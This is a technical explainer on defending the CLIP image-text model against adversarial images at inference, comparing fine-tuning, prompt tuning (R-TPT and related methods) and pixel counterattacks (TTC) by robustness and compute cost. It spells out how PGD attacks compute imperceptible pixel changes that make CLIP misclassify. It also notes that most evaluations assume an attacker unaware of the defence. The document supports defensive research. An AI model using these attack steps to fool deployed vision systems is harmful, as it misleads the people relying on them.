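# Defending CLIP against adversarial images at inference without gradient optimisation, and what it costs

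## How CLIP classifies images, how it is attacked, and what a defence at inference can change

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that matches images with text. OpenAI released it in 2021 after training it on 400 million pairs of images and captions, and many later systems, including chatbots that answer questions about pictures, use its image encoder. CLIP can sort images into categories for which it had no labelled examples, because the user names the categories in words. Like nearly every other neural network, it can misclassify an image after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. An attacker who computes such a change succeeds on almost every image. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial image.

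A defender can train the model further to resist adversarial images, or leave the model unchanged and process each image differently at inference (also called test time). Inference-time defences for CLIP appeared around 2025, and many more have followed. Many of them solve a small optimisation problem for every image, which can make classification tens of times slower. Others need only some extra ordinary runs of the model. These faster defences may have drawbacks, which depend on how CLIP classifies an image and where a defence can intervene.

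### Zero-shot classification

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP's two networks together. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a sentence into a vector with the same number of entries. CLIP then divides each vector by its length, so every resulting embedding lies on the surface of a sphere of radius one. Training pulled the embeddings of an image and its caption together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart.

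To classify a picture, the user writes one sentence, or prompt, for each class, typically "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog" and so on. Call the image embedding $z$ and the text embedding of class $k$ $t_k$. Because both have length one, their dot product $z \cdot t_k$ equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. A softmax turns these similarities into probabilities:

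$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z \cdot t_k / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z \cdot t_j / \tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the closest class. *R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.01 as the default, which multiplies each similarity by 100.

In a small example with two classes and two-dimensional embeddings, the text embedding for "cat" is (0.8, 0.6) and the one for "dog" is (0.6, 0.8). The image encoder outputs (12, 5), and dividing this vector by its length, 13, gives the image embedding (0.923, 0.385). Its similarity to "cat" is 0.8 × 0.923 + 0.6 × 0.385 = 0.969, and its similarity to "dog" is 0.862. A softmax over these similarities would give "cat" a probability of only 53%. Dividing them by 0.01 first increases the gap from 0.108 to 10.8 and the probability of "cat" to 99.998%.

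Now suppose a change to the pixels moves the image embedding to (0.6, 0.8). Its similarity to "cat" is still 0.96, but its similarity to "dog" is 1, and after temperature scaling this gap of 0.04 gives "dog" a probability of 98%. An attacked image can therefore produce a confident wrong answer while its embedding remains close to that of the correct text.

The text embeddings depend only on the class names, so a user can compute them once and reuse them for every image. Each new image then needs only one run of the image encoder and a few dot products.

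### How an attacker computes the change

Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its true class and $L$ for the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, which is near zero when CLIP gives the true class a high probability and grows as that probability falls. In the example the loss for "cat" rose from 0.00002 to 4.0. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible within a limit:

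$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The condition means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Ordinary image files store each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 allows a change of one level and 4/255 a change of four. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) consider changes of 2/255 completely imperceptible but think a user might notice 4/255 when looking closely.

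The standard way to search for $\delta$ is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the usual test of robustness. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The attacker runs the current image through the encoder, computes the loss, and backpropagates to get its gradient with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x L$. The attacker then uses the gradient's sign to move each pixel value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. The projection $\Pi$ pulls back any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original. In *T-VSS*, for example, Jang, Seo and colleagues (2026) attack the larger CLIP models with 100 steps of size $\epsilon/4$ at a budget of 4/255. A pixel can reach the edge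 of its allowed range in four such steps, and the remaining steps adjust which edge it ends up at.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network which withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. They based this on running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and finding that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Their networks were small image classifiers, and the attacker took gradients through the same model that was being tested.

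Even short PGD runs are enough to defeat undefended CLIP. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) tested ten-step PGD on 16 datasets. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on clean images to 2.7% at a budget of 1/255 and to 0.1% at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues used a stronger attack on a larger version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, and average accuracy over 13 datasets fell from 73.1% to zero at 2/255.

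Nearly all work on inference defences assumes that the attacker has CLIP's weights and can compute gradients through them, but knows nothing of the defence. Xing and colleagues state the assumption in those terms, Jang and colleagues call it "defense-oblivious", and Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, generate every attacked image before the defence runs. Sheng and colleagues argue that the assumption is realistic because few organisations can afford to train a model like CLIP, so most deploy one of a handful of public versions. An attacker can download the same version but cannot see the processing around it.

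That argument fits someone who posts altered pictures on the web without knowing which system will read them better than it fits someone attacking a known service, since the researchers who design these defences usually publish their code. Mądry and colleagues also argued for PGD on the condition that gradients pass through the whole system that produces the answer, and under this assumption they do not. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, can get around defences of this type on conventional models.

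### Why defenders moved away from retraining

The older remedy is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers, in which the attacker maximises the loss on each image and the developer adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise the result:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

During training, the developer generates PGD images and optimises the model to classify them correctly. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, applied this to CLIP with a method now called TeCoA. They fine-tuned the image encoder on attacked images from one dataset, using the text embeddings of that dataset's classes as targets, and found that the model also became more robust on datasets not used in fine-tuning. Robust accuracy, the share of attacked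 images classified correctly, rose by more than 31 percentage points on average over 16 datasets.

TeCoA can cause problems on clean images because it fits the encoder to one fixed list of classes. As Schlarmann and colleagues point out, nothing in its loss preserves how the encoder relates images to any other text. Their alternative, FARE, uses no labels or text and trains the new encoder to keep its output for an attacked image close to the original encoder's output for the clean one. They prove that this also limits the change in an image's cosine similarity to any sentence, which is at most twice the distance between the old and new outputs, divided by the length of the longer one.

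Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on TinyImageNet with each of the two methods, and with a related one, PMG-AFT, using a budget of 1/255. They then measured average accuracy on 16 other datasets.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD at 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.5 | 2.7 |
| Fine-tuned on clean images only | 55.8 | 2.9 |
| TeCoA | 40.3 | 26.5 |
| PMG-AFT | 42.3 | 28.8 |
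| FARE | 51.0 | 20.0 |

Fine-tuning CLIP with TeCoA lowers its clean accuracy by 21 points, and with FARE by about 10. Fine-tuning on ordinary TinyImageNet images alone lowers it by nearly 6 points, so some of the loss is not due to adversarial images. On TinyImageNet, all the fine-tuned models are more accurate than the original on clean images, which Xing and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting.

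The loss of clean accuracy depends on the training set-up. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14 on the much larger ImageNet. When they trained at 2/255, average clean accuracy over 13 other datasets fell from 73.1% to 67.0% with FARE and to 60.0% with TeCoA. At 4/255, it fell to 61.1% with FARE and 54.2% with TeCoA. The loss also varied widely between datasets. TeCoA at 4/255 lost 5 points on Caltech, a collection of everyday objects, and 40 points on a dataset of car models.

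Papers on inference defences also object to the computation that adversarial fine-tuning requires, but this objection looks weaker. FARE's two passes over ImageNet took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP, which is a lot for someone who has only downloaded the model but little for the organisations that train such models. The loss of clean accuracy is harder to dismiss, because most images that a deployed classifier receives are presumably clean.

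Comparisons between fine-tuned models and inference defences need care because the attacks can differ. When Xing and colleagues test a fine-tuned model, PGD takes its gradients through the fine-tuned weights, so the attacker knows the whole defence. When they test an inference defence, PGD takes them only through the underlying model. In their survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Fu and Zhang (2026) conclude from a table of such results that training-free defences are more robust than fine-tuning, but part of that advantage may come from the easier test.

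### Prompt, pixels or embedding

With the weights fixed, CLIP's answer depends only on the products $z \cdot t_k$. A defender can change the prompts that produce the $t_k$, the pixels that produce $z$, or $z$ itself. Unlike the attacker, the defender doesn't know the true class $y$, and so cannot run PGD in reverse to lower the loss. Every defence therefore needs a substitute signal that it can compute from the received image alone.

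R-TPT, a method by Sheng and colleagues, treats the words around the class name in the prompt as adjustable vectors. It tunes them until CLIP's predictions on several transformed copies of the image, or views, become more concentrated on one class. This requires computing a gradient from the predictions back through the text encoder. Because the prompt changes, the text encoder also has to recompute the stored embeddings for all the classes, which for ImageNet means processing a thousand sentences. Tuning the prompt does not undo the attack's change to the image embedding. Sheng and colleagues note that it shifts the boundaries between classes only a little, often too little to correct the classification of an attacked image, so they add a weighted average over the views.

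A defence that changes the pixels leaves the text embeddings intact. In TTC (test-time counterattacks), Xing and colleagues add a second perturbation to the received image, using PGD to move the image's embedding as far as possible from where it started. This requires a backward pass through the image encoder to the pixels, which number about 150,000 values for a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. Cropping, flipping or blurring the image also changes the pixels, but needs no gradient because it involves no optimisation.

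The embedding is far smaller, with 512 numbers in CLIP's ViT-B models, and CLIP computes the answer from it using only dot products and a softmax. In the example above, the attack moved the embedding to (0.6, 0.8). Adding (0.3, −0.3) gives (0.9, 0.5), and after rescaling to length one its similarity is 0.991 to "cat" and 0.913 to "dog". This correction takes a few arithmetic operations and no further run of either encoder. Finding the right direction is hard because the defender has only the attacked embedding, not the clean one. Gradient-free defences estimate the direction from forward passes on transformed or noisy copies of the image, or from the text embeddings.

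There is some evidence that the same correction can work for different views of an image. Jang and colleagues took 50,000 ImageNet pictures in clean and attacked versions, made 63 transformed views of each, and measured how the attack displaced each view's embedding. The displacements of different views had an average cosine similarity of 0.50 for ViT-B/16 and 0.31 for ResNet-50, an older type of encoder. Unrelated directions in so many dimensions would score close to zero. The displacement is therefore partly shared across views, and a single shift can undo some of it, but much of it differs from view to view.

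Their own defence, T-VSS, falls between the two families. It encodes 64 views once, stores the embeddings, and finds the few directions in which the views differ most from the received image. It then takes one gradient step for each image to choose a shift along those directions. The gradient passes through the softmax and the dot products but stops at the stored embeddings, so T-VSS never backpropagates through an encoder. Since the encoders account for nearly all of the computation, T-VSS belongs with the gradient-free defences in how much compute it needs.

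### Training-free and gradient-free

The literature uses "training-free" in at least two senses. Xing and colleagues call TTC training-free because it never changes CLIP's weights, although it runs PGD on incoming images. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *AGC*, object that TTC, R-TPT and TTP all need backpropagation at inference and are "not strictly training-free". They reserve the term for defences like their own AGC, which uses only forward passes.

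A training-free defence leaves the model's weights unchanged, while a gradient-free defence needs no backward pass through an encoder at inference. TTC is training-free but not gradient-free.

Fu and Zhang's survey sorts defences another way, by when they act and whether they change parameters. Its three classes are training-time, test-time adaptation and training-free. R-TPT falls under test-time adaptation because Fu and Zhang count the tuned prompt as a parameter. TTC is classed as training-free because it tunes pixels, which are not parameters. The same class includes AOM, which corrects the embedding using noisy copies and runs no optimisation.

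| Defence | What it changes | Weights changed? | Backward pass through an encoder at inference? | Class in Fu and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, FARE | Image encoder | Yes | No | Training-time |
| R-TPT | Prompt | No | Yes, text encoder | Test-time adaptation |
| TTC | Pixels | No | Yes, image encoder | Training-free |
| AOM | Image embedding | No | No | Training-free |
| AGC | Image embedding | No | No | Not included |
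| T-VSS | Image embedding | No | No (one gradient step on stored embeddings) | Not included |

The survey's classes are consistent, but they do not reflect how much computation each defence needs to run. Fu and Zhang describe the training-free class as having "minimal computational overhead", which fits AOM much better than TTC.

### Counting the cost

Forward passes are a natural measure of the compute used at inference. One forward pass is one run of one input through an encoder. Plain CLIP with stored text embeddings needs one forward pass per image. A defence that averages over nine views needs nine, and AGC needs 33 by default because it uses 32 transformed views and the original.

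A backward pass that computes all gradients takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes. About half of that goes to gradients for the weights and half to gradients for each layer's input. A defender who keeps the weights fixed can skip the weight gradients, so a gradient step on the pixels takes about as much compute as two forward passes, including the forward pass in the step itself. By this count the 100-step attack takes about 200 forward passes per image, but the attacker runs it only once and can spend hours on it. A defender who uses gradient steps must run them on every image that arrives, clean or attacked, unless a quick test lets the clean ones skip them.

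Backward passes also take memory. When the program runs only a forward pass, it can discard each layer's output as soon as the next layer has used it. A backward pass uses these outputs, called activations, so the program must keep them for every layer and every view in the batch.

Running time is not proportional to the number of passes, because a graphics processor can handle many views in one batch, while each gradient step has to wait for the one before it. Li and colleagues measured 9.1 milliseconds per image for AGC's 33 passes and 5.7 for plain CLIP. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), which used different hardware, reports that TTC takes about 10 times as long as plain CLIP and R-TPT about 52 times as long.

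## Tuning the prompt for each image: R-TPT

R-TPT and its relatives tune the prompt by gradient descent, so they need a loss that requires no label. They use the entropy of CLIP's predictions, which measures how undecided the model is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has a probability of 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. For two classes, the maximum is log 2, about 0.693. The prompt affects the predictions only through the text encoder, which is a deep network, so no formula gives the best prompt. The defender instead computes how the entropy changes with each number in the prompt and moves the prompt slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy.

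Entropy is a risky substitute for a label because lowering it for a single prediction makes CLIP more confident in the class it already predicts, which is usually wrong on an attacked image. Prompt methods therefore use many views of the image. Cropping or flipping moves the perturbation away from the position the attacker computed it for, so CLIP may classify some of the views correctly.

### From TPT to R-TPT

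Shu, Nie and colleagues introduced test-time prompt tuning (TPT) in 2022 to make CLIP more accurate on pictures unlike its training data, not to stop attacks. TPT makes transformed views of the image, keeps a set $B$ of views with low-entropy predictions, averages those predictions into $\bar p$, and tunes the prompt to minimise the marginal entropy $H(\bar p)$. This works on clean images but not on attacked ones. When Sheng and colleagues ran TPT on ImageNet with ResNet-50 CLIP, clean accuracy rose from 58.2% to 60.7%, but robust accuracy at 1/255 rose only from 0.1% to 0.3%.

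They explain the failure by splitting the marginal entropy into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\Big[H(p^b) + \mathrm{KL}(p^b\,\|\,\bar p)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $p^b$ is the prediction for view $b$. The pointwise entropy $H(p^b)$ is low when CLIP is confident about that view. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the view's prediction equals the average and grows as the two differ more, so minimising it makes the views' predictions agree.

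In the earlier example, CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 98% for the attacked cat picture. Suppose the perturbation works less well on a cropped copy, and CLIP gives "cat" 80%.

| | Attacked original | Cropped view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cat" | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Probability of "dog" | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Pointwise entropy | 0.098 | 0.500 | 0.299 |
| KL divergence from the average prediction | 0.437 | 0.318 | 0.378 |

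The marginal entropy is 0.299 + 0.378 = 0.677. The average prediction favours "dog", so TPT lowers the entropy by making "dog" even more likely. Let $s$ be the logarithm of the ratio of a view's "cat" probability to its "dog" probability. The marginal entropy rises by 0.029 per unit of $s$ in the cropped view and by 0.004 per unit in the original. Gradient descent therefore pushes both views towards "dog", and pushes harder on the cropped view, which CLIP had classified correctly.

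R-TPT drops the KL term and minimises only the average pointwise entropy. The slopes are now −0.111 for the cropped view and +0.038 for the original, so the cropped view moves towards "cat" and the original moves further towards "dog". Both views share the same prompt, so if a change to the prompt shifts $s$ equally in both, the cropped view's larger slope sets the direction and the step favours "cat".

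The original image has little influence on the prompt because CLIP's prediction for it is already almost certain and its entropy can barely fall. A view has no influence if CLIP is split evenly between the classes on it, so the method depends on CLIP already favouring the correct class on some views. On a clean image, dropping the KL term makes little difference. If CLIP had given the original a 98% probability of "cat", the pointwise part would be the same and the KL part would be only 0.047.

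Sheng and colleagues never compare the two losses with everything else held fixed, so their experiments do not test this argument directly. Later evidence suggests that agreement between views is harmful only when the views agree on the wrong thing. *SS-TPT* (Kim and Um, 2026) restores a KL term but compares each view with a weighted average of the others that gives suspicious views little weight. On ten datasets, this raised robust accuracy from 45.5% to 46.8% and clean accuracy from 54.2% to 55.1%.

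### What R-TPT does with one image

The prompt's four adjustable vectors start as the words "a photo of a". R-TPT uses AugMix, a standard recipe for image transformations, to make 63 random views of the received image, then encodes them together with the received image itself.

From these 64 inputs, R-TPT selects those with the lowest-entropy predictions for tuning. This removes views in which a crop has cut out the object and left CLIP uncertain, but it does not reliably remove the attacked original, because an attack tends to produce a confident prediction. *ATAC* (2025), a later defence that corrects the image embedding, is based partly on the objection that CLIP can also be confidently wrong about transformed views, which can mislead R-TPT.

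R-TPT then takes one step on the prompt with Adam, a common optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.005. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's size, and on the first step the estimate is the size of the entry itself. Each number in the prompt therefore moves by about 0.005 whatever the size of its gradient, and the gradient's sign determines the direction, as in PGD.

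Finally, R-TPT averages the predictions for all 64 inputs, including those it left out of the tuning. It weights each one by its reliability, which is its average cosine similarity to its $K$ nearest neighbours among the other embeddings:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \in N_i} z_i \cdot z_j$$

A softmax turns the values of $r_i$ into weights. An attacked original should get a low weight, because transformations weaken the perturbation, so the embeddings of the views lie close together and the original lies apart from them. Sheng and colleagues show an attacked ImageNet picture whose original receives a weight close to zero, and a clean original that receives a high one. Their formula has no temperature, so a gap of 0.4 in reliability would change a weight by a factor of only 1.5, and their code presumably scales the values first. Results on DTD, a dataset of textures, were stable when the number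 of neighbours $K$ was between 10 and 30.

This weighting fails if the attack moves many views to the same wrong place, because those views would then be each other's nearest neighbours. Kim and Um acknowledge this limitation in their own method, which also favours views in dense regions, but they expect it to be rare.

### Why the cost grows with the number of classes

R-TPT cannot reuse stored text embeddings, because the four vectors it adjusts appear in every class prompt. For each image, the text encoder processes all the class prompts so that R-TPT can compute the entropy. The gradient then passes back through the encoder to the four vectors, and the encoder processes all the prompts again with the updated vectors. Since the encoder's weights stay fixed, the backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is roughly three forward passes per class. The starting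 prompt is the same for every image, so a program could skip the first pass by keeping its activations in memory, but the other two depend on the image.

The 37 classes of Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, require about 111 text passes per image, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes require about 3,000. In the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, a text pass takes roughly a sixth as much compute as an image pass, because the text encoder is smaller and reads a shorter sequence. Tuning therefore adds the equivalent of about 19 image passes on Pets and about 500 on ImageNet. On both datasets, the 64 inputs need 64 image passes. R-TPT needs no backward pass through the image encoder and can reuse the image embeddings after tuning.

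Tuning also takes memory. On Caltech101, which has about 100 classes, Kim and Um measured peak memory of 941 megabytes for plain averaging of the views and 2,355 megabytes for R-TPT, using ResNet-50 and 15 views. They attribute the difference to the optimiser's buffers, but Adam stores only two extra numbers for each number in the prompt. The text encoder's activations for about 100 sentences are a more likely cause, and these would grow with the number of classes.

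Sheng and colleagues timed R-TPT on UCF101, a dataset of 101 human actions, with an RTX 3090 graphics card.

| Views | Seconds per image | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.58 | 41.0 |
| 32 | 0.28 | 40.8 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 40.0 |

The text encoder does the same work regardless of the number of views, so with 101 classes it takes at most 0.20 of the 0.58 seconds. Most of the time at 64 views is spent making and encoding the views. Sheng and colleagues published no timings for ImageNet, where the split should be different.

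In this table, using 16 views instead of 64 lowers robust accuracy by one point and saves about two thirds of the time. The loss is larger on other encoders. When Kim and Um reduced R-TPT from 63 transformed views to 15 on Caltech101 with ResNet-50, robust accuracy fell from 79.8% to 69.3%. With ViT-B/16 and 15 views, they measured 78.5% on the same dataset, where Sheng and colleagues had reported 82.0% with the full number of views.

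### What the gradient step adds

Sheng and colleagues tested R-TPT with different parts switched on and off, using ResNet-50 against seven-step PGD at 1/255. The table gives averages over eight specialised datasets, such as those of car models and flowers, and, separately, over ImageNet and four of its variants.

| Averaging of views | Prompt tuning | Eight datasets, clean (%) | Eight datasets, robust (%) | ImageNet group, clean (%) | ImageNet group, robust (%) |
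|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 53.2 | 2.4 | 44.2 | 0.3 |
| None | Yes | 55.2 | 3.6 | 47.2 | 0.7 |
| Equal weights | No | 50.6 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 29.5 |
| Equal weights | Yes | 53.3 | 44.3 | 46.7 | 34.2 |
| Reliability weights | No | 51.6 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 33.4 |
| Reliability weights | Yes | 53.7 | 45.8 | 47.1 | 35.4 |

Almost all of the robustness comes from averaging, which needs no gradient. Averaging with reliability weights reaches 44.3% on the eight datasets without tuning. The gradient step that tunes the prompt adds 1.5 points there and 2.0 on the ImageNet group. With equal weights, tuning adds more, 3.0 and 4.7 points respectively, so the weighting and the tuning seem to correct some of the same errors.

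The second row has the same figures as TPT in Sheng and colleagues' main results, so it probably still includes the KL term. It confirms that a new prompt alone rarely rescues an attacked image. Another of their experiments supports this. Undefended CLIP was vulnerable to attacks computed on DTD with each of six prompts, including "a toy" and "art of the" followed by the class name, so an attacker doesn't need to know the defender's wording.

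The gradient step does more for clean accuracy. Averaging with reliability weights lowers clean accuracy on the eight datasets from undefended CLIP's 53.2% to 51.6%, and tuning raises it to 53.7%. With the stronger ViT-B/16 encoder, R-TPT reaches 61.1%, compared with 61.4% for undefended CLIP and 58.4% for plain averaging. The eight-dataset average includes a large loss on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, where R-TPT lowers clean accuracy from 42.2% to 34.7% and reaches a robust accuracy of only 8.5%.

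Sheng and colleagues' robust averages over the eight datasets are too high because of an error in the results for Aircraft, a dataset of aeroplane models. Every method's robust accuracy on Aircraft is listed as identical to its clean accuracy. Even undefended ViT-B/16 appears to keep all of its 23.9% accuracy under attack, although it scores zero on the other seven datasets. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (Hai, Wang and Wei, 2026) gives the same R-TPT results for those seven but 13.2% for Aircraft, which lowers R-TPT's average on ViT-B/16 from 41.2% to 39.9%.

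The same error affects the ablation. Kim and Um measured 11.0% for R-TPT on Aircraft with ResNet-50 and 15 views, but Sheng and colleagues report 17.5%, so the correct average for the full method is probably slightly less than one point below 45.8%. The gain from tuning should change less, because the error inflates both rows. The ImageNet columns are unaffected because they do not include Aircraft.

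The tables also allow a rare comparison between R-TPT and fine-tuned models on what appears to be the same test. At 4/255 on ViT-B/32, Sheng and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 32.2% for TeCoA in one table and 13.1% in another. The first table seems to use attacks computed on the original CLIP, as the tests of R-TPT do, while the second seems to use attacks computed through TeCoA's own weights. On the first, easier test, FARE reaches 40.3% and R-TPT 36.6%, or 35.3% with Hai and colleagues' figure for Aircraft. R-TPT has higher clean accuracy, at 57.1% against FARE's 42.2%.

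If averaging provides most of the robustness, a better choice of views might make the gradient step unnecessary. Li and colleagues report that averaging without tuning, over only the most effective type of transformation, beat earlier defences in their tests.

### Did related methods reduce the cost?

The four defences below also tune prompts for each image. Only SS-TPT has published timings that show it running faster than R-TPT, which it achieves by using fewer views.

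| Method | Timing conditions | Views | Seconds per image | R-TPT in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPT | ViT encoders, A100 | 64 | 0.095 to 0.166, added to CLIP's own time | Not tested |
| A-TPT | ViT-B/16, Pets, RTX 4090 | 64 | 2.71 | Not timed |
| A-TPT | ViT-B/16, Pets, RTX 4090 | 16 | 0.53 | Not timed |
| SS-TPT | ResNet-50, Caltech101, A100 | 15 | 0.74 | 1.67 with 63 views |
| RITA | ViT-B/16, eight datasets | 64 | 1.76 | 1.70 |

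*TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which is slightly older than R-TPT, keeps TPT's marginal entropy, computed on the most confident 10% of the views. It can also add adjustable vectors (image prompts) to the image encoder's input, which requires a backward pass through that encoder. A further loss term pulls the average and spread of the views' embeddings at each layer towards values stored in advance from ImageNet. Tuning only the image prompts added 0.095 seconds per image, and tuning text prompts as well brought this to about 0.166 seconds.

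These figures are low, but TAPT starts from prompts that Wang and colleagues had already trained on attacked ImageNet images, so some of its computation happens before inference. That training seems to matter, because when Kim and Um ran TAPT from an ordinary prompt, with 15 views and an attack budget of 4/255, its robust accuracy averaged 11.4%, compared with 39.1% for R-TPT.

The defender also can't simply keep tuning one prompt across images. Wang and colleagues normally reset the prompt before each image. Without resets, robust accuracy fell from 49.9% to 0.5% on ImageNet and from 47.9% to 3.8% on ten other datasets. They also warn that an attacker could poison a prompt that carries over between images.

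A-TPT needs more computation. Hai and colleagues designed it for classes that differ only in small details, which a random crop can easily remove. For each view, it sends a gradient back into the image encoder to find the regions CLIP relies on. It protects those regions from strong transformations, and later gives less weight to views in which CLIP's attention is scattered. On ViT-B/16, its robust accuracy is 45.7%, nearly six points above R-TPT's corrected average, and its clean accuracy is 63.0%. With 64 views, it takes 2.71 seconds per image on Pets, even though that dataset has few classes. Using 16 views cuts the time by four fifths and lowers robust accuracy on Pets only from 70.5% to 69.8%.

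SS-TPT scores the quality of each view in two ways. One score compares CLIP's prediction for the view with its prediction for a slightly altered copy, and the other measures how close the view's embedding is to those of the other views. These scores weight the views in the KL term and in the final average. On Caltech101, SS-TPT with 15 views reaches 81.0% robust accuracy in 0.74 seconds, while R-TPT with 63 views reaches 79.8% in 1.67 seconds. SS-TPT has the same peak memory as R-TPT at 15 views because it still sends gradients through the text encoder.

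Most of its benefit also comes from the weighted average. In Kim and Um's ablation, robust accuracy rises from 40.8% to 45.5% when they weight the final predictions, and to 46.8% when they add the new KL term to the tuning.

RITA, introduced in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives each class four prompts and compares the whole set of views with the whole set of prompts. It uses optimal transport, which measures the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. RITA also stores high-confidence views from earlier images and uses them to classify later ones, so its answer can depend on which images came before. It takes about as long as R-TPT and, at 1/255 on ViT-B/16, raises robust accuracy from 50.5% to 52.7%.

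It is unclear how much of this depends on tuning. Zhu and colleagues describe one gradient step on the prompts for each image, but their pseudocode encodes the prompts once and never updates them. Their timings also include MTA, which combines views without a backward pass through an encoder and takes 1.20 seconds per image. Removing the gradient step therefore saves less than a third of R-TPT's time in this test, whose datasets have at most about 200 classes.

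## Changing the pixels by gradient steps: TTC, CSR and TTP

Changing the pixels moves the image embedding, which tuning the prompt cannot do. The gradients have to pass through the larger image encoder, but the amount of computation no longer grows with the number of classes.

### Pushing the image away from its own embedding

TTC starts from a guess about what an attack does. Xing and colleagues suppose that the attacker has trapped the image in a small, bad region of embedding space, and that CLIP's encoder is sensitive enough for another small change to the pixels to get it out. TTC therefore maximises the distance from the starting point:

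$$\max_{\delta}\; \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255$$

Here $f(x)$ is the image encoder's output before CLIP scales it to length one. Schlarmann and colleagues had used the same objective to attack CLIP without labels, and TTC uses it to defend CLIP.

TTC first adds random noise $\delta_0$ of up to 4/255 to every pixel value and measures how far the encoder's output drifts, relative to its length:

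$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x+\delta_0) - f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

If $\tau$ is 0.2 or more, TTC treats the image as clean and classifies the noisy copy. Otherwise it starts from the noise and takes $N$ PGD steps, each of which increases the embedding's distance from $f(x)$.

The final change is a weighted sum of the noise and the result of every step. The weight of step $i$ is proportional to $e^{2i}$, counting the noise as step 0, so with the default two steps the noise gets 1.6% of the weight, the first step 11.7% and the second 86.7%. By the earlier count, the whole procedure then takes the equivalent of about seven forward passes: two for the check, four for the gradient steps and one to classify the result. An image that passes the check needs only the first two passes.

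TTC averages 39.2% robust accuracy over 16 datasets against ten-step PGD at 1/255, compared with 2.7% for undefended CLIP. Random noise of the same size, without any gradient steps, reaches only 3.9%. Nearly all of TTC's gain therefore comes from the gradient, whereas in R-TPT the gradient adds a few points to what averaging achieves. TTC lowers clean accuracy from 61.5% to 59.8%.

At 4/255, Xing and colleagues raise the number of steps, $N$, to five, which gives 20.6% robust accuracy and 56.0% clean accuracy. They list the extra computation at inference and the difficulty of choosing $N$ as limitations. At 1/255, fewer than three steps are enough for most datasets and further steps start to damage the image, but defending against an attack at 4/255 takes more. A defender who does not know the attacker's budget cannot tell which case applies, and Xing and colleagues recommend at most three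 steps. The wrong choice can greatly reduce accuracy, which on clean ImageNet images falls from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five.

TTC can also run on a fine-tuned model. At 1/255, it raises FARE's robust accuracy from 20.0% to 33.9%, but TeCoA's only from 26.5% to 29.1%. Xing and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning makes the encoder far less sensitive to small changes in the pixels, which weakens both the attack and TTC's counterattack. Neither combination is as robust as TTC on the original CLIP. In all three cases, the attacker knows the model's weights but not the defence.

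### False stability

The check on $\tau$ relies on an effect that Xing and colleagues call false stability. When they added noise of 1/255 or 4/255 to 100 images from each dataset, the attacked images drifted less than the clean ones. With stronger noise, the drift of attacked images rose steeply, while that of clean images grew steadily.

They explain this by treating the encoder as linear for small noise $n$, so that $f(x+n) \approx f(x) + Jn$. The Jacobian $J$ lists how much each output number changes with each pixel value. They argue that PGD has already moved the attacked image in the direction that changes the output most, and that random noise has almost no component in that direction.

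This argument is incomplete, because random noise on a clean image has almost no component in that direction either. If each pixel's noise is uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the expected squared drift is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Jn\|^2 = \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2$$

The drift thus measures the encoder's total sensitivity over all directions. False stability means that this total is lower at the attacked image than at the clean one, and the derivation does not explain why. It is better to treat false stability as a pattern in images attacked with PGD, since other kinds of attack might not produce it.

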